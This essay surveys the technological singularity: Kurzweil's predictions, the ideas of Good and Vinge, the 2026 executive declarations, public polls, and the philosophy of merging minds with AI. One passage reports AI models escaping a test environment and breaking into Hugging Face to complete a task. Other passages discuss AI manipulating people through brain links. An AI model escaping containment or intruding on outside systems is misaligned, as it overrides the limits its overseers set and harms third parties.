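# The technological singularity and the merger of human and machine minds: the predictions, the evidence and the argument about distraction

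## The singularity and Kurzweil's dated predictions

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes too fast or too deep for people to predict. Writers disagree about whether it would come from a machine more intelligent than any person or from a general speeding up of technology. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose books popularized the idea, has in mind a merger of human thinking with artificial intelligence (AI).

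In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by the end of the 2020s and a singularity in 2045. He kept both dates in a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Software in a data centre could fulfil the AI prediction without changing any human brain. His prediction that human and machine minds will merge also requires a working connection between living brain tissue and computers, so it depends on surgery, materials and neuroscience as well as AI.

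Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that turns brain activity into commands for a machine, sends signals into the brain, or does both. BCIs already exist, mostly as medical devices. A nanobot is a hypothetical robot small enough to travel through the finest blood vessels and work among brain cells. Whole brain emulation, or uploading, would be a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave like the original, but nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

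### From von Neumann to Vinge

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense is in an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found computer science. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend about accelerating technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam's summary does not mention intelligent machines, and as a recollection of one conversation it is limited evidence of what von Neumann meant.

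In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. This is Good's version of what later writers call the singularity. His argument does not rely on a trend line, but it does assume that each round of design makes the next one possible, which Good took to follow from his definition.

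Good also answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to produce human brains by the usual method. Good conceded that a machine of ordinary ability would be a poor investment, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the money. On this view, machines would pass through human-level intelligence quickly. Good added that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

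Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, used von Neumann's word for the arrival of Good's machine. By his own account in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, under *Singularity*, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He published the idea in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, comparing the coming transition to the centre of a black hole, which no observer can see into. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave the idea its standard form, in which the singularity is the creation of intelligence greater than human, after which people can no longer foresee or control what happens. Vinge distinguished this from von Neumann's notion, which he took to concern ordinary technical progress carried very far.

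Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open. He based it largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He noted that Good had thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century, but that forecast failed. Vinge also described how he might be wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. In that case, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed for further progress, and the singularity might never come.

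### People as part of the new intelligence

Good and Vinge both gave humans a part in the path to superhuman intelligence before Kurzweil did. Good expected people and computers working in very close partnership to perform the best intellectual feats, but only until someone built an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge counted such partnership as one of four routes to superhuman intelligence, along with AI, large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely an easier route than pure AI, because it builds on a mind that already works.

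Vinge, however, was guarded about direct links to the brain. He thought that a link carrying even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but only if researchers understood the fine structure of vision and could place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. He thought it would be far harder still to add a fast new channel alongside the brain's existing pathways, which is close to what Kurzweil predicts for the 2030s.

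In his 2024 account, Kurzweil predicts that people will connect the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that does most of the higher thinking, to "layers of virtual neurons" running on remote computers, and will gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. "This event is what I mean by the Singularity," he writes. He expects it to arrive steadily through existing trends, above all the falling price of computation. He uses the word only as a metaphor for a future that present minds cannot grasp, and does not expect the rate of change to become infinite. He expects people to improve their minds fast enough to adapt. Vinge, by contrast, expected all previous rules to be thrown away, "perhaps in the blink of an eye".

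Kurzweil's definition of the singularity has changed. In the questions and answers that accompanied the 2005 book, Kurzweil called an intimate merger of people and technology "just the precursor" to the singularity, which would come when machine intelligence, with access to its own design, improved itself too quickly for unenhanced people to follow. That definition is close to Good's. By 2024, Kurzweil was using the term for the merger itself, but still predicted it for 2045.

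The change affects what would count as fulfilling the prediction. Self-improving AI could satisfy the 2005 definition without any brain implants, but it would not be enough for the 2024 definition, which requires connecting the human neocortex to the cloud. Nobody has such a connection, so when several technology executives declared in 2026 that the singularity had begun, their claim made sense only if they meant something closer to Good's or Vinge's definition.

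### Do the meanings fit together?

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, distinguished three schools of thought about the singularity. He gave each a core claim and a strong claim, and argued that the schools are compatible only in their weaker forms.

Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change. Its core claim is that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict the dates of future inventions with fair precision. Vinge's school, the event horizon, holds that minds smarter than ours would make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that such a future is absolutely unpredictable. Good's school, to which Yudkowsky assigned himself, holds that smarter minds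 are better at making minds smarter still. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

If each improvement leads on average to more than one other, the process keeps growing until it meets a physical limit. At an average of 0.9, a single improvement would produce ten in all, counting itself, and the process would then die out.

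Yudkowsky wrote that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example was a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular shrinking of transistors, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. If Vinge is right, the forecaster is trying to predict what a mind beyond human understanding will do, and if Good is right, progress after that arrival will be much faster than under Moore's law.

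The objection is much stronger against Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, than against his date for human-level AI, 2029. Extending a trend line up to human-level AI conflicts with none of the schools, and Vinge did so himself. The 2045 date extends the trend sixteen years past that point. Kurzweil has a partial answer. He pointed out in 2005 that physicists have learned a good deal about black holes without entering one, and his trend already includes feedback, since each generation of computers helps engineers design the next. But the historical trend records the work of human engineers, and the 2045 date depends on the further assumption that the same doubling time would hold once machines do the designing.

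### The dates

The table below sets out the predictions that bear on human-level AI and on merger, with the book in which Kurzweil made each one.

| Date | Prediction | Book |
|---|---|---|
| About 2020 | $1,000 buys 10 quadrillion calculations per second, his estimate for the whole human brain | 2005 |
| Mid-2020s | Researchers have effective models of all regions of the brain | 2005 |
| 2020s | Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, reaches maturity | 2005 |
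| 2029 | AI passes the Turing test and reaches the human level | 2005 and 2024 |
| 2030 | $1,000 buys about a thousand times the computing power of a human brain | 2005 |
| By about 2034 | Simple BCIs affect daily life much as smartphones do | 2024 |
| 2030s | The nonbiological part of human intelligence predominates | 2005 |
| 2030s | People connect the neocortex to the cloud | 2024 |
| About 2040 | The technology exists to upload a particular mind | 2005 |
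| 2045 | The machine intelligence created in that year is a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005 | 2005 |
| 2045 | People have extended their minds "many millions-fold" | 2024 |

Kurzweil's oldest date is 2029, for human-level AI. He first published it in 1999 and has not changed it since, although in Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) he said the milestone would probably come sooner. He ties it to the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if they cannot tell which is which. Kurzweil has a bet on the outcome with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that Kurzweil considers much stricter than usual. In the Science Friday interview he also described the milestone as a computer that can do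 anything a human can do, which is a broader standard because a program might pass for a person in conversation and still be unable to do much of what people do.

In the same interview, Kurzweil also kept his 2045 date for the singularity. He said people already use their phones as an extension of memory, but phones are slow, and he expects thoughts from the cloud to appear in the mind without any typing.

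In 2005 Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s, but his 2024 book has it still "maturing" in the 2030s. This delay of roughly ten years matters because nanobots are his intended means of connecting minds to machines. In a talk reported by MIT Sloan, he described robots in the bloodstream that would link the brain to an external neocortex. He has not changed his date for the singularity, so the delay leaves much less time to test the devices in people.

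Kurzweil also expects digital likenesses of people. In 2005 he described billions of nanobots scanning a brain from inside its capillaries, so that its owner could store the result as a backup or run it on faster hardware. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*, a review of the 2024 book, describes people who keep part of their identity in the cloud and might recover it in a newly made body after a fatal accident. A likeness that only talks like someone is far easier to make than either, because it has to convince friends and relatives rather than reproduce what the brain would do.

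The two figures for 2045 measure different things. The 2005 book's figure of a billion covers all the machine intelligence created in that year, whether or not it is connected to a person. The 2024 book's figure of millions refers to the growth of human minds. If every living person's mind grew a millionfold, the total would be a million times present human intelligence, a thousandth of the earlier figure. In both figures, Kurzweil uses computing power as a stand-in for intelligence, which has no agreed unit. A brain with access to a million times more computation would not necessarily think a million times better. Kurzweil has also not set a test for 2045 comparable to the one he and Kapor agreed on for 2029.

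## Public attention to the singularity

In 2026 the heads of several technology companies announced that the singularity had begun or was close. By November a leading business magazine had published a package of articles on the subject. In one of them, *Welcome to the singularity*, Kahn (2026) reported Silicon Valley's view that AI now drives change faster than people can keep up. Newspapers and websites also kept repeating Kurzweil's prediction of a merger between humans and machines in 2045. Both kinds of story use the word "singularity", so a reader could easily take the announcements as news about the merger.

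In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, the blogger Pedersen fitted curves to several series of figures about AI. The measures of capability and cost rose in straight lines, while the number of research papers about "emergence", the appearance of unexpected abilities in AI models, followed a curve heading towards infinity. He concluded that human attention was growing in this way and machine capability was not. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because one of his capability measures was a multiple-choice exam whose scores stop at 100% and so could not rise towards infinity.

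### The declarations of 2026

Elon Musk had been saying since January that the singularity had arrived, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). By the end of April, the founders of the payments company Stripe were saying so on stage. In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, Patrick Collison recalls opening the previous day's programme by announcing "day 119 of the singularity", counting from January 1.

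On May 19 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, closed the main presentation at Google's developer conference by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity." When Albergotti (2026) asked him about it a few hours later, in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, Hassabis said he took the term to mean "the era that we're in". He mentioned faster progress in science and mathematics, and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks), which were starting to work. McDowell (2026) reported that he used the image again at Stanford, saying that in ten years people would realize they had been standing in the foothills. His position on timing is unclear, because foothills suggest that the singularity is still ahead, while an era "that we're in" has already started.

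Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" on July 22, in response to a post about recent AI advances. He repeated it about a week later, adding that AI was already superhuman at many things, but did not define "singularity" in either post.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, followed on July 25, saying on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) noted that OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that two of its models had escaped a closed testing environment during a security test. The models had then broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for material that would help them complete the test.

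Altman had been more exact a year before, in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He opened that essay with the equally bold claim that "the takeoff has started", but explained that he meant researchers were using AI to build better AI, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement is the current name for the loop that Good described, and Altman wrote that the larval version "isn't the same thing" as a system rewriting its own code unaided. He left out that qualification on the podcast, as Shivam pointed out in *AI singularity explained*. Altman's essay also described the singularity as happening "bit by bit", with each wonder becoming routine. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, criticized this description because any new capability could then count as another sign that the singularity has arrived.

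In a letter to investors on August 19, Stripe (2026) called the singularity a "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked term" and said the company had decided that the singularity began on January 1. The founders used the term to mean a large upward turn in long-run trends, such as a huge increase in the rate at which people start new firms. They distinguished this from "millenarian forecasts", or prophecies of the end of the present age. Their definition concerns economic growth and does not require a machine more intelligent than a person.

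In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave the Per Jacobsson Foundation Lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok. He described a loop in which better AI helps scientists make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and these support better AI. *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) quoted him as saying of this loop, "I believe that this year we've gained convincing evidence that it has now begun." He also presented an extreme scenario, modelled by Anthropic's economists, in which American output grows from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. In May, Clark (2026) had written in his newsletter, *Import AI 458*, that people "might soon" build an AI system able to develop its own successor, and had treated that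 as the event that would transform the world. His standard in October was looser, because the loop he described in Bangkok can include human scientists.

These declarations were about software, research and economic growth, not a merger of minds. Altman has written about merging, but as a separate subject. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* recounts that in 2017 he called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" and reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley put it between 2025 and 2075. His 2025 essay lists high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces among the discoveries that might arrive by about 2035, and expects some people to "plug in". The November magazine package also treated the subjects separately. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) gives the question of merging brains with AI its own heading, with answers from Kurzweil and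 the philosopher Susan Schneider, and quotes Altman under a different heading, on whether AI can share human values.

### The replies

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said on a podcast in March that AGI had in effect been achieved. He later dismissed talk of the singularity as speculative and "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. The two remarks are compatible, since a machine could match people at most mental work without setting off a runaway process.

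Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been met. Shivam reports that Russell pointed to Altman's statement a month earlier that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, a strange forecast for someone who thinks AI already improves itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was less dismissive. He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but thought that current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience while at work. He said that using one is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". He also compared the singularity to a fall into a black hole, in which the traveller notices nothing at the moment of crossing. If that is right, neither Altman nor his critics can be sure whether the crossing has happened.

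Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, argued that a language model cannot make itself smarter, because training fixes its internal settings and nothing it does afterwards changes them. The model that broke into Hugging Face was identical before and after the break-in. This is correct about a single model, but Good's argument requires only that a machine can design a better one, not that it can alter itself, and a fixed model can write code and produce training data for its successor. Their stronger point is that people still start and direct each round of improvement. They also argued that human and machine intelligence cannot be ranked on a single scale, so it makes no sense to ask which is higher. This counts equally against Altman's talk of surpassing people and Kurzweil's figure of a millionfold increase by 2045.

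The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined what they meant. That is a fair criticism of Musk, but less fair of Stripe and Clark, who gave loose definitions. Marcus added that people can still switch the systems off, and that no single moment is likely to deserve to be called the singularity, certainly not in this decade.

The Hugging Face break-in also divided opinion. James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, agreed with Altman and saw it as evidence that AI had "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, and "that didn't happen at all". The models were carrying out a task people had given them, though in a way nobody had foreseen, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. The incident is good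 evidence that the models were poorly contained, but it does not show that they had goals of their own.

### How the 2045 date returns as news

Much of the press coverage of Kurzweil's date goes back to an interview he gave the *Guardian* in 2024, when his second book on the singularity came out. He gave the paper an easily quoted forecast: "We are going to expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045." Other outlets quickly ran stories based on the interview. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll 'expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045'* quoted the interview at length to ridicule it, which brought the prediction to readers who might never have seen the original.

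The same quotations were still circulating as news in November 2026. *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* ("People will reach the singularity within 19 years"; Orf, 2026) is a Croatian newspaper's reprint of an article from the American magazine *Popular Mechanics*. The number in the headline is 2045 minus 2026. Kurzweil's remarks come from the *Guardian* interview and a TED talk, and the other experts in the article were speaking in July 2024. In the article, Kurzweil stands by his "five-year" prediction of human-level AI, although the predicted year, 2029, was five years away in 2024. The article mentions no new implant, nanobot or clinical trial.

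An article of this kind can run every year with a smaller number of years in it, which makes the event seem closer even if the technology has not advanced. Orf also writes that experts once mocked the forecast of human-level AI by 2029, but that it is starting to look important with only a few years left. He concludes that nothing at present suggests otherwise. But the progress he has in mind is in AI, which supports the 2029 date and not the merger in his headline.

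### Why the idea appeals

The British philosopher John Gray gives a religious explanation in *The Immortalization Commission* (2011). He argued that after Darwin some people turned to science for the escape from death that religion had promised, and he counted Kurzweil's hopes as a recent case. Kurzweil's predictions resemble religious ones in offering a date, a transformed humanity and a way to bring back the dead. Stripe's founders evidently saw the association, because they took care to disown it. FT Alphaville still criticised them in *The silicon god delusion*, which recalled a time when such talk from a chief executive would have brought "the priest and the doctor running". The religious explanation fits the merger much better than it fits a letter about the rate at which people start firms. It also leaves open whether the forecast is right, because people can hope for something that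 does happen.

Fear of death is a simpler motive, and Kurzweil is open about it. He told the *Guardian* that he takes about 80 pills a day and expects that by the early 2030s medicine will restore each year of life lost to ageing. If that fails, he plans to have his body frozen. He has also fed his late father's writings into a program, and said that using it was "a little bit like talking to him". Kurzweil was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, so he needs the medical forecast to come true to see the merger. This may explain why he and some of his readers want the predicted dates to be right, but it explains little about Altman or Clark, whose declarations don't promise longer lives.

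Commercial interest explains more of what happened in 2026. Stripe's letter announced its largest acquisition, a company that routes requests between AI models, and the founders wrote that staying private was a growing advantage in the singularity. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) took this to mean that any sale of shares to the public was on hold indefinitely, and TechSpot (2026) concluded that Stripe's singularity was "all about money". Altman and Clark help to run companies that sell AI, and Kurzweil advises Subsense, a company developing brain-computer interfaces. But commercial interest alone does not predict what people say about the singularity. Nvidia's chief executive called the idea made up, even though Nvidia has profited from the AI boom as much as any company.

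Visible progress in AI best explains the timing of the declarations. They came in a year when AI agents began to do long tasks unaided and a model helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem that had been open for decades. Kurzweil's date has been in print since 2005, and AI companies have had a motive to exaggerate for years, so neither explains the timing as well. Brain implants made no comparable progress that year.

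### What the public thinks

Pollsters have asked about AI and brain chips, but seldom about the singularity by name. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Half were more concerned and 10% were more excited. Of the same respondents, 53% expected AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively, while 16% expected it to improve that ability. The majority view is close to the opposite of Kurzweil's forecast that AI will enlarge the mind.

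Pew had asked about brain chips earlier, in November 2021, when it surveyed 10,260 American adults about implants that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. The question concerned enhancement, not treatment for paralysis or disease. Of those surveyed, 56% thought widespread use would be a bad idea for society, 13% thought it a good idea, and the rest were unsure. 78% would not want such an implant themselves. Kurzweil responded to this reluctance in the *Guardian* interview by saying that people "thought they didn't want phones either". But a phone can be put down or replaced without surgery. Respondents were also judging a device that did not exist, so their answers could move either way once they saw one work.

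Both polls cover only the United States and predate the declarations of 2026. More recently, after Altman's podcast appearance, traders on the betting site Polymarket put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of the year at 11%, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*. That figure reflects only the views of people who chose to bet, and only on what one company would announce.

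## What counts as a merger, and why some people want one

"Merger" can mean anything from constant use of a chatbot to a mind that no longer needs a living brain. If forecasters do not say which meaning they intend, their predictions are hard to prove wrong. The table sorts the possibilities into five grades, from loosest to strictest, and gives a test for whether each has been reached.

| Grade | What it involves | Test |
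|---|---|---|
| 1. Reliance | Constant use of AI through the eyes, ears and hands | Would the person's everyday thinking suffer noticeably without the AI? |
| 2. Reading | A device that takes commands from the brain | Can the person give a command without moving a muscle? |
| 3. Two-way link | A device that also writes information into the brain | Does information also come back without passing through the sense organs? |
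| 4. Extra cortex | Artificial circuits that do part of the person's thinking | Can the person think with the circuits without asking them a question and taking in an answer? |
| 5. Replacement or copying | An artificial brain | Would the thinking continue if the living brain stopped? |

Most grade 2 devices today are implants, but a device qualifies by the route its signal takes, whether or not it requires surgery. *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) describes the start-up Conduit's plans for a headband that would turn thoughts into text from outside the skull. If it works, it will also be a grade 2 device.

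The line between grades 3 and 4 is the hardest to draw. Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a 2017 article that draws on interviews with Elon Musk and others, helps by dividing access to the cloud into four levels. At the lowest level, a person asks for a fact and the answer appears as text in the mind's eye. At the next, the person asks and a second later simply knows the answer. At the level above that, the person knows the fact as soon as they want it and cannot tell whether it came from the cloud or from memory. At the highest level, the person could download *Moby-Dick* and discuss its themes as if they had read it.

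The two lower levels are exchanges of messages, so they belong in grade 3. Grade 4 begins when the user no longer has to ask. The writer Ramez Naam, who helped to work out the levels, thought the top level would take a very long time to arrive, if it ever did. Only a grade 4 device would fulfil Kurzweil's prediction that virtual neurons will extend the neocortex.

Grade 5 includes uploading. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) reports that Altman told the *New Yorker* in 2016 that uploading brains to the cloud was the "full-on-crazy version" of a merge and that he would love it. He has also signed up with Nectome, a company that hopes to make this possible after death. Replacing one damaged brain region with an artificial part would still be grade 4, because the person would still need the rest of the living brain. Whether an uploaded copy would be the same person is a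 separate question.

### Hard cases

A phone is grade 1 even if its owner never puts it down, because the owner still receives all its output through the eyes and ears and gives every command with the fingers or the voice.

A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical signals and delivers them to the auditory nerve. It writes information but reads none, so it meets half of the requirements for grade 3 without meeting those for grade 2. A deep brain stimulator, which sends electrical pulses into the brain to reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease, meets none of the grades because its pulses change how the brain works but give the patient no information. Some newer models also record brain activity and adjust the pulses in response, which makes them two-way in an engineering sense, but they still give the patient no information.

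Descriptions of existing implants often overstate their grade. In 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, the company Musk founded in 2016 to link brains with computers. The implant reads signals from his motor cortex and lets him move a cursor, which is grade 2. Vance, in *The Merge*, a cover story for *LIFE*, writes that while others reach AI through chat windows, Arbaugh would have it "fused right into his brain". But if Arbaugh uses the cursor to type to a chatbot, he reads the reply on a screen like anyone else.

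A speech implant is harder to classify when its language model completes the user's sentences. Suppose a paralysed woman begins a sentence and the model supplies the last four words. The device is grade 2, because signals travel only outward and she finds out what the model has proposed by reading or hearing it. Whether the sentence is hers is a harder question. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) uses the word "midtended" for cases like this, in which generative AI comes between an intention and the finished act. It discusses the risks to authenticity and the risk that creative skills will waste away.

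Bashkansky imagines a stronger case, set in 2027. A woman wearing a headband glances at some charts and feels confused by the labels. A decoder, guessing from what she is likely to say, writes an instruction to relabel the legend and sends it automatically. Later, while she makes coffee, a passing thought about a lunch guest leads an AI agent to start updating a different chart. Bashkansky presents this as a pleasant future, but it is unclear whether the wearer ordered the second change. A reasonable rule would be that the words are hers if she can see them and stop them before they are sent, which automatic sending prevents.

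### The extended mind

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, made a well-known philosophical argument that even grade 1 can make a tool part of someone's mind. (Andy Clark is a philosopher, not the Jack Clark of Anthropic.) They began with the video game *Tetris*, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. A player can rotate a shape mentally, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or press a button, which takes about 300, including the time to choose it. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so the button does some of their thinking. Clark and Chalmers then imagined a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would count the implant's work as thinking. The button does the same work, and its only obvious difference is that it lies outside the skull, so ruling it out for that reason would assume the point in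 dispute.

From this they drew the general principle that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head.

They extended the argument from thinking to beliefs with the story of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. To visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address and walks there too. She believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Since the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, he too believed it before he looked it up.

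Clark and Chalmers named four features that make Otto's case convincing. Otto uses the notebook constantly, can get at the information easily, trusts it automatically, and consciously accepted it when he wrote it down. They were unsure whether the last feature was necessary, and thought the Internet would probably fail on several counts. A chatbot may always be at hand, but it has a similar problem, because a careful user checks its answers and has not already accepted the new ones. An assistant that holds a person's own notes comes closer to Otto's notebook. In an interview noted by the education researcher Stephen Downes, Clark said that people would soon "routinely extend our minds" with personalized AI. But he also told New Scientist that people who rely on such services become vulnerable if the services fail.

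The main objection is that a tool can be connected to a mind without being part of it. Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke: "Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4?" They say Clark would have to answer that it was coupled to the mathematician. They use the term "coupling-constitution fallacy" for inferring that one thing is part of another because the two are connected. A nerve, for instance, makes a muscle contract but is not part of the muscle.

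For Adams and Aizawa, whether something counts as part of the mind depends on the kind of process that goes on inside it. They propose that thinking must involve representations that have meaning in their own right. The ink in Otto's notebook means 53rd Street only because people agree on how to read it, while his brain states need no such agreement. They also argue from psychological evidence that brains process information on different principles from notebooks, DVD players and other tools. But they admit that psychology has no settled theory of what makes a process cognitive.

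In his reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark attributes much of the dispute to "crossed wires" and denies that he committed the fallacy. The joke is unfair to him, because a single neuron does not think that 2 + 2 = 4 either, yet it belongs to a system that does. The objection about the kind of process is more serious, because it challenges the claim that the notebook and the memory do the same job. On a more cautious view, which *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* calls embedded cognition, people think with the help of tools, but the tools are not parts of the mind.

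Neither side thinks that surgically implanting a device determines whether it is part of the mind. Clark and Chalmers would count a plug-in memory module as part of the mind for as long as it was plugged in, but they would also count a notebook. Adams and Aizawa would not count a calculator even if a surgeon put it inside the skull. Virtual neurons that worked on the same principles as the cortex could satisfy both sides, but they are much harder to build than a fast connection to a chatbot.

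### A merge that has already begun

Altman wrote in *The Merge* (2017) that the merge was already "a few years in". His evidence was that phones direct what people do, social media feeds determine how they feel and search engines determine what they think. All of this is grade 1. He added that the merge could take many forms, and that people might plug electrodes into their brains or "just become really close friends with a chatbot".

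This definition is so broad that none of the Silicon Valley guesses Altman reported, which ranged from 2025 to 2075, could be wrong. A forecaster could claim success by citing chatbot friendships, even if nobody had implanted an electrode, and readers might take that as evidence that implants or uploading are on schedule. Altman argues, correctly, that a gradual process has no single starting date, but such a process can still have stages, and he did not say which stage the guesses referred to.

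Hudson (2017) made a similar complaint soon afterwards in *We're not in the merge*. He was fairly sure that the merge had not started and asked which signs would show that it had. He also noticed that Altman had changed the subject from the singularity to an acceleration of human intelligence, which "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them".

Musk also uses the loose sense, but does not consider that kind of merger a success. In Fridman's *Elon Musk*, a 2024 podcast interview, he says that anyone with a phone and a laptop is "already a cyborg", but complains that the connection is far too slow.

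### The argument for merging

Some people want a merger for its own sake. Bashkansky hopes that AI will come to feel like a sixth sense. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reports that Alex Blania, who founded Merge Labs with Altman and others, wants a device that "widens our own experience of the world". Musk and Altman most often give a more urgent reason. In April 2017 Musk wrote that Neuralink's aspiration was "to avoid AI becoming other". Shen (2017), in *Elon Musk Invented Neuralink Because He’s Worried About a Terminator-Style Attack*, took this remark to be about hostile machines. Musk and Altman's reasoning has five premises.

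1. AI will become far more intelligent than unaided people, and nobody will prevent it.
2. People who stay separate from it will lose out, either to the AI or to people who have joined it.
3. A fast link to the brain would let people keep pace with AI.
4. The link would keep AI under human direction.
5. Engineers can provide the link before AI leaves people behind.

The conclusion is that people should merge with AI. Even if AI does surpass people, it also depends on the other four premises, each of which is open to doubt.

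One reason for wanting a merger is to keep pace with AI. Musk told Fridman that people average less than one bit per second of communication over a whole day, while an AI might communicate at terabits per second. For the AI, he said, a conversation with a person would be "like talking to a tree". He thought that implants might reach a megabit per second in about five years, which is more than a million times his figure for people but only a millionth of a terabit per second.

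A faster link also doesn't speed up the person's own share of the work. In *Tetris*, the machine takes about 100 milliseconds to rotate a shape, and the player takes about 200 milliseconds to choose the button. Even an infinitely fast machine would only cut the total from 300 milliseconds to 200. *GPT is all you need* cites evidence that teams of people and AI can outperform either alone. That can happen while each side has something the other lacks, but Musk's argument concerns AI that is better at nearly everything.

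Musk's best reply is that people would set the goals, even if they couldn't match the AI's speed. He says the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system, the older part of the brain behind drives such as hunger and sex, yet spends most of its effort trying to satisfy that system. AI could serve the whole brain in the same way. This answers the point about speed, because a slow part can set goals for a fast one. But Musk would have to give up the claim that people would keep pace, and the plan would depend on the AI obeying them.

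The cortex and the limbic system evolved together over millions of years, but a cable between a brain and a computer only carries information. It does not give the computer a reason to serve the brain. If the link can also write to the brain, the AI gains a new way to influence the person. An AI with the goal of satisfying the limbic system could stimulate it directly, without doing anything the person had asked for.

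Other people could also gain access through the link. Wait But Why warns that a hacker might change a person's vote or identity without that person knowing. Altman's own examples of the merge are of machines directing people, which is an odd reason to want more of it. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* raises the possibility that a person could become an extension of a machine's thinking, instead of the other way round.

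An advocate can answer that refusing the link does not stop machines from influencing people, because phones and feeds already do so without an implant. Developers could also build links that only read from the brain, and Bashkansky expects those to come first. A read-only link does not alter the brain's contents, but it does not guarantee the person control, because software still has to infer what the person meant, and it has to infer more when the signal is noisier. OpenAI expects "AI operating systems that can interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals (*Investing in Merge Labs*, 2026).

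Some people want to merge with AI so that they are not left behind. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk compares people to gorillas and chimpanzees, which humans pushed into small areas of the world after becoming much smarter than other primates. Altman argues that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. Both arguments assume that AI will want things that people also want. If it does not, people without implants can ask it for help in ordinary language and lose little except time. If it does, connecting it to people's brains will not change what it wants, so merging helps less in the case that Musk and Altman fear.

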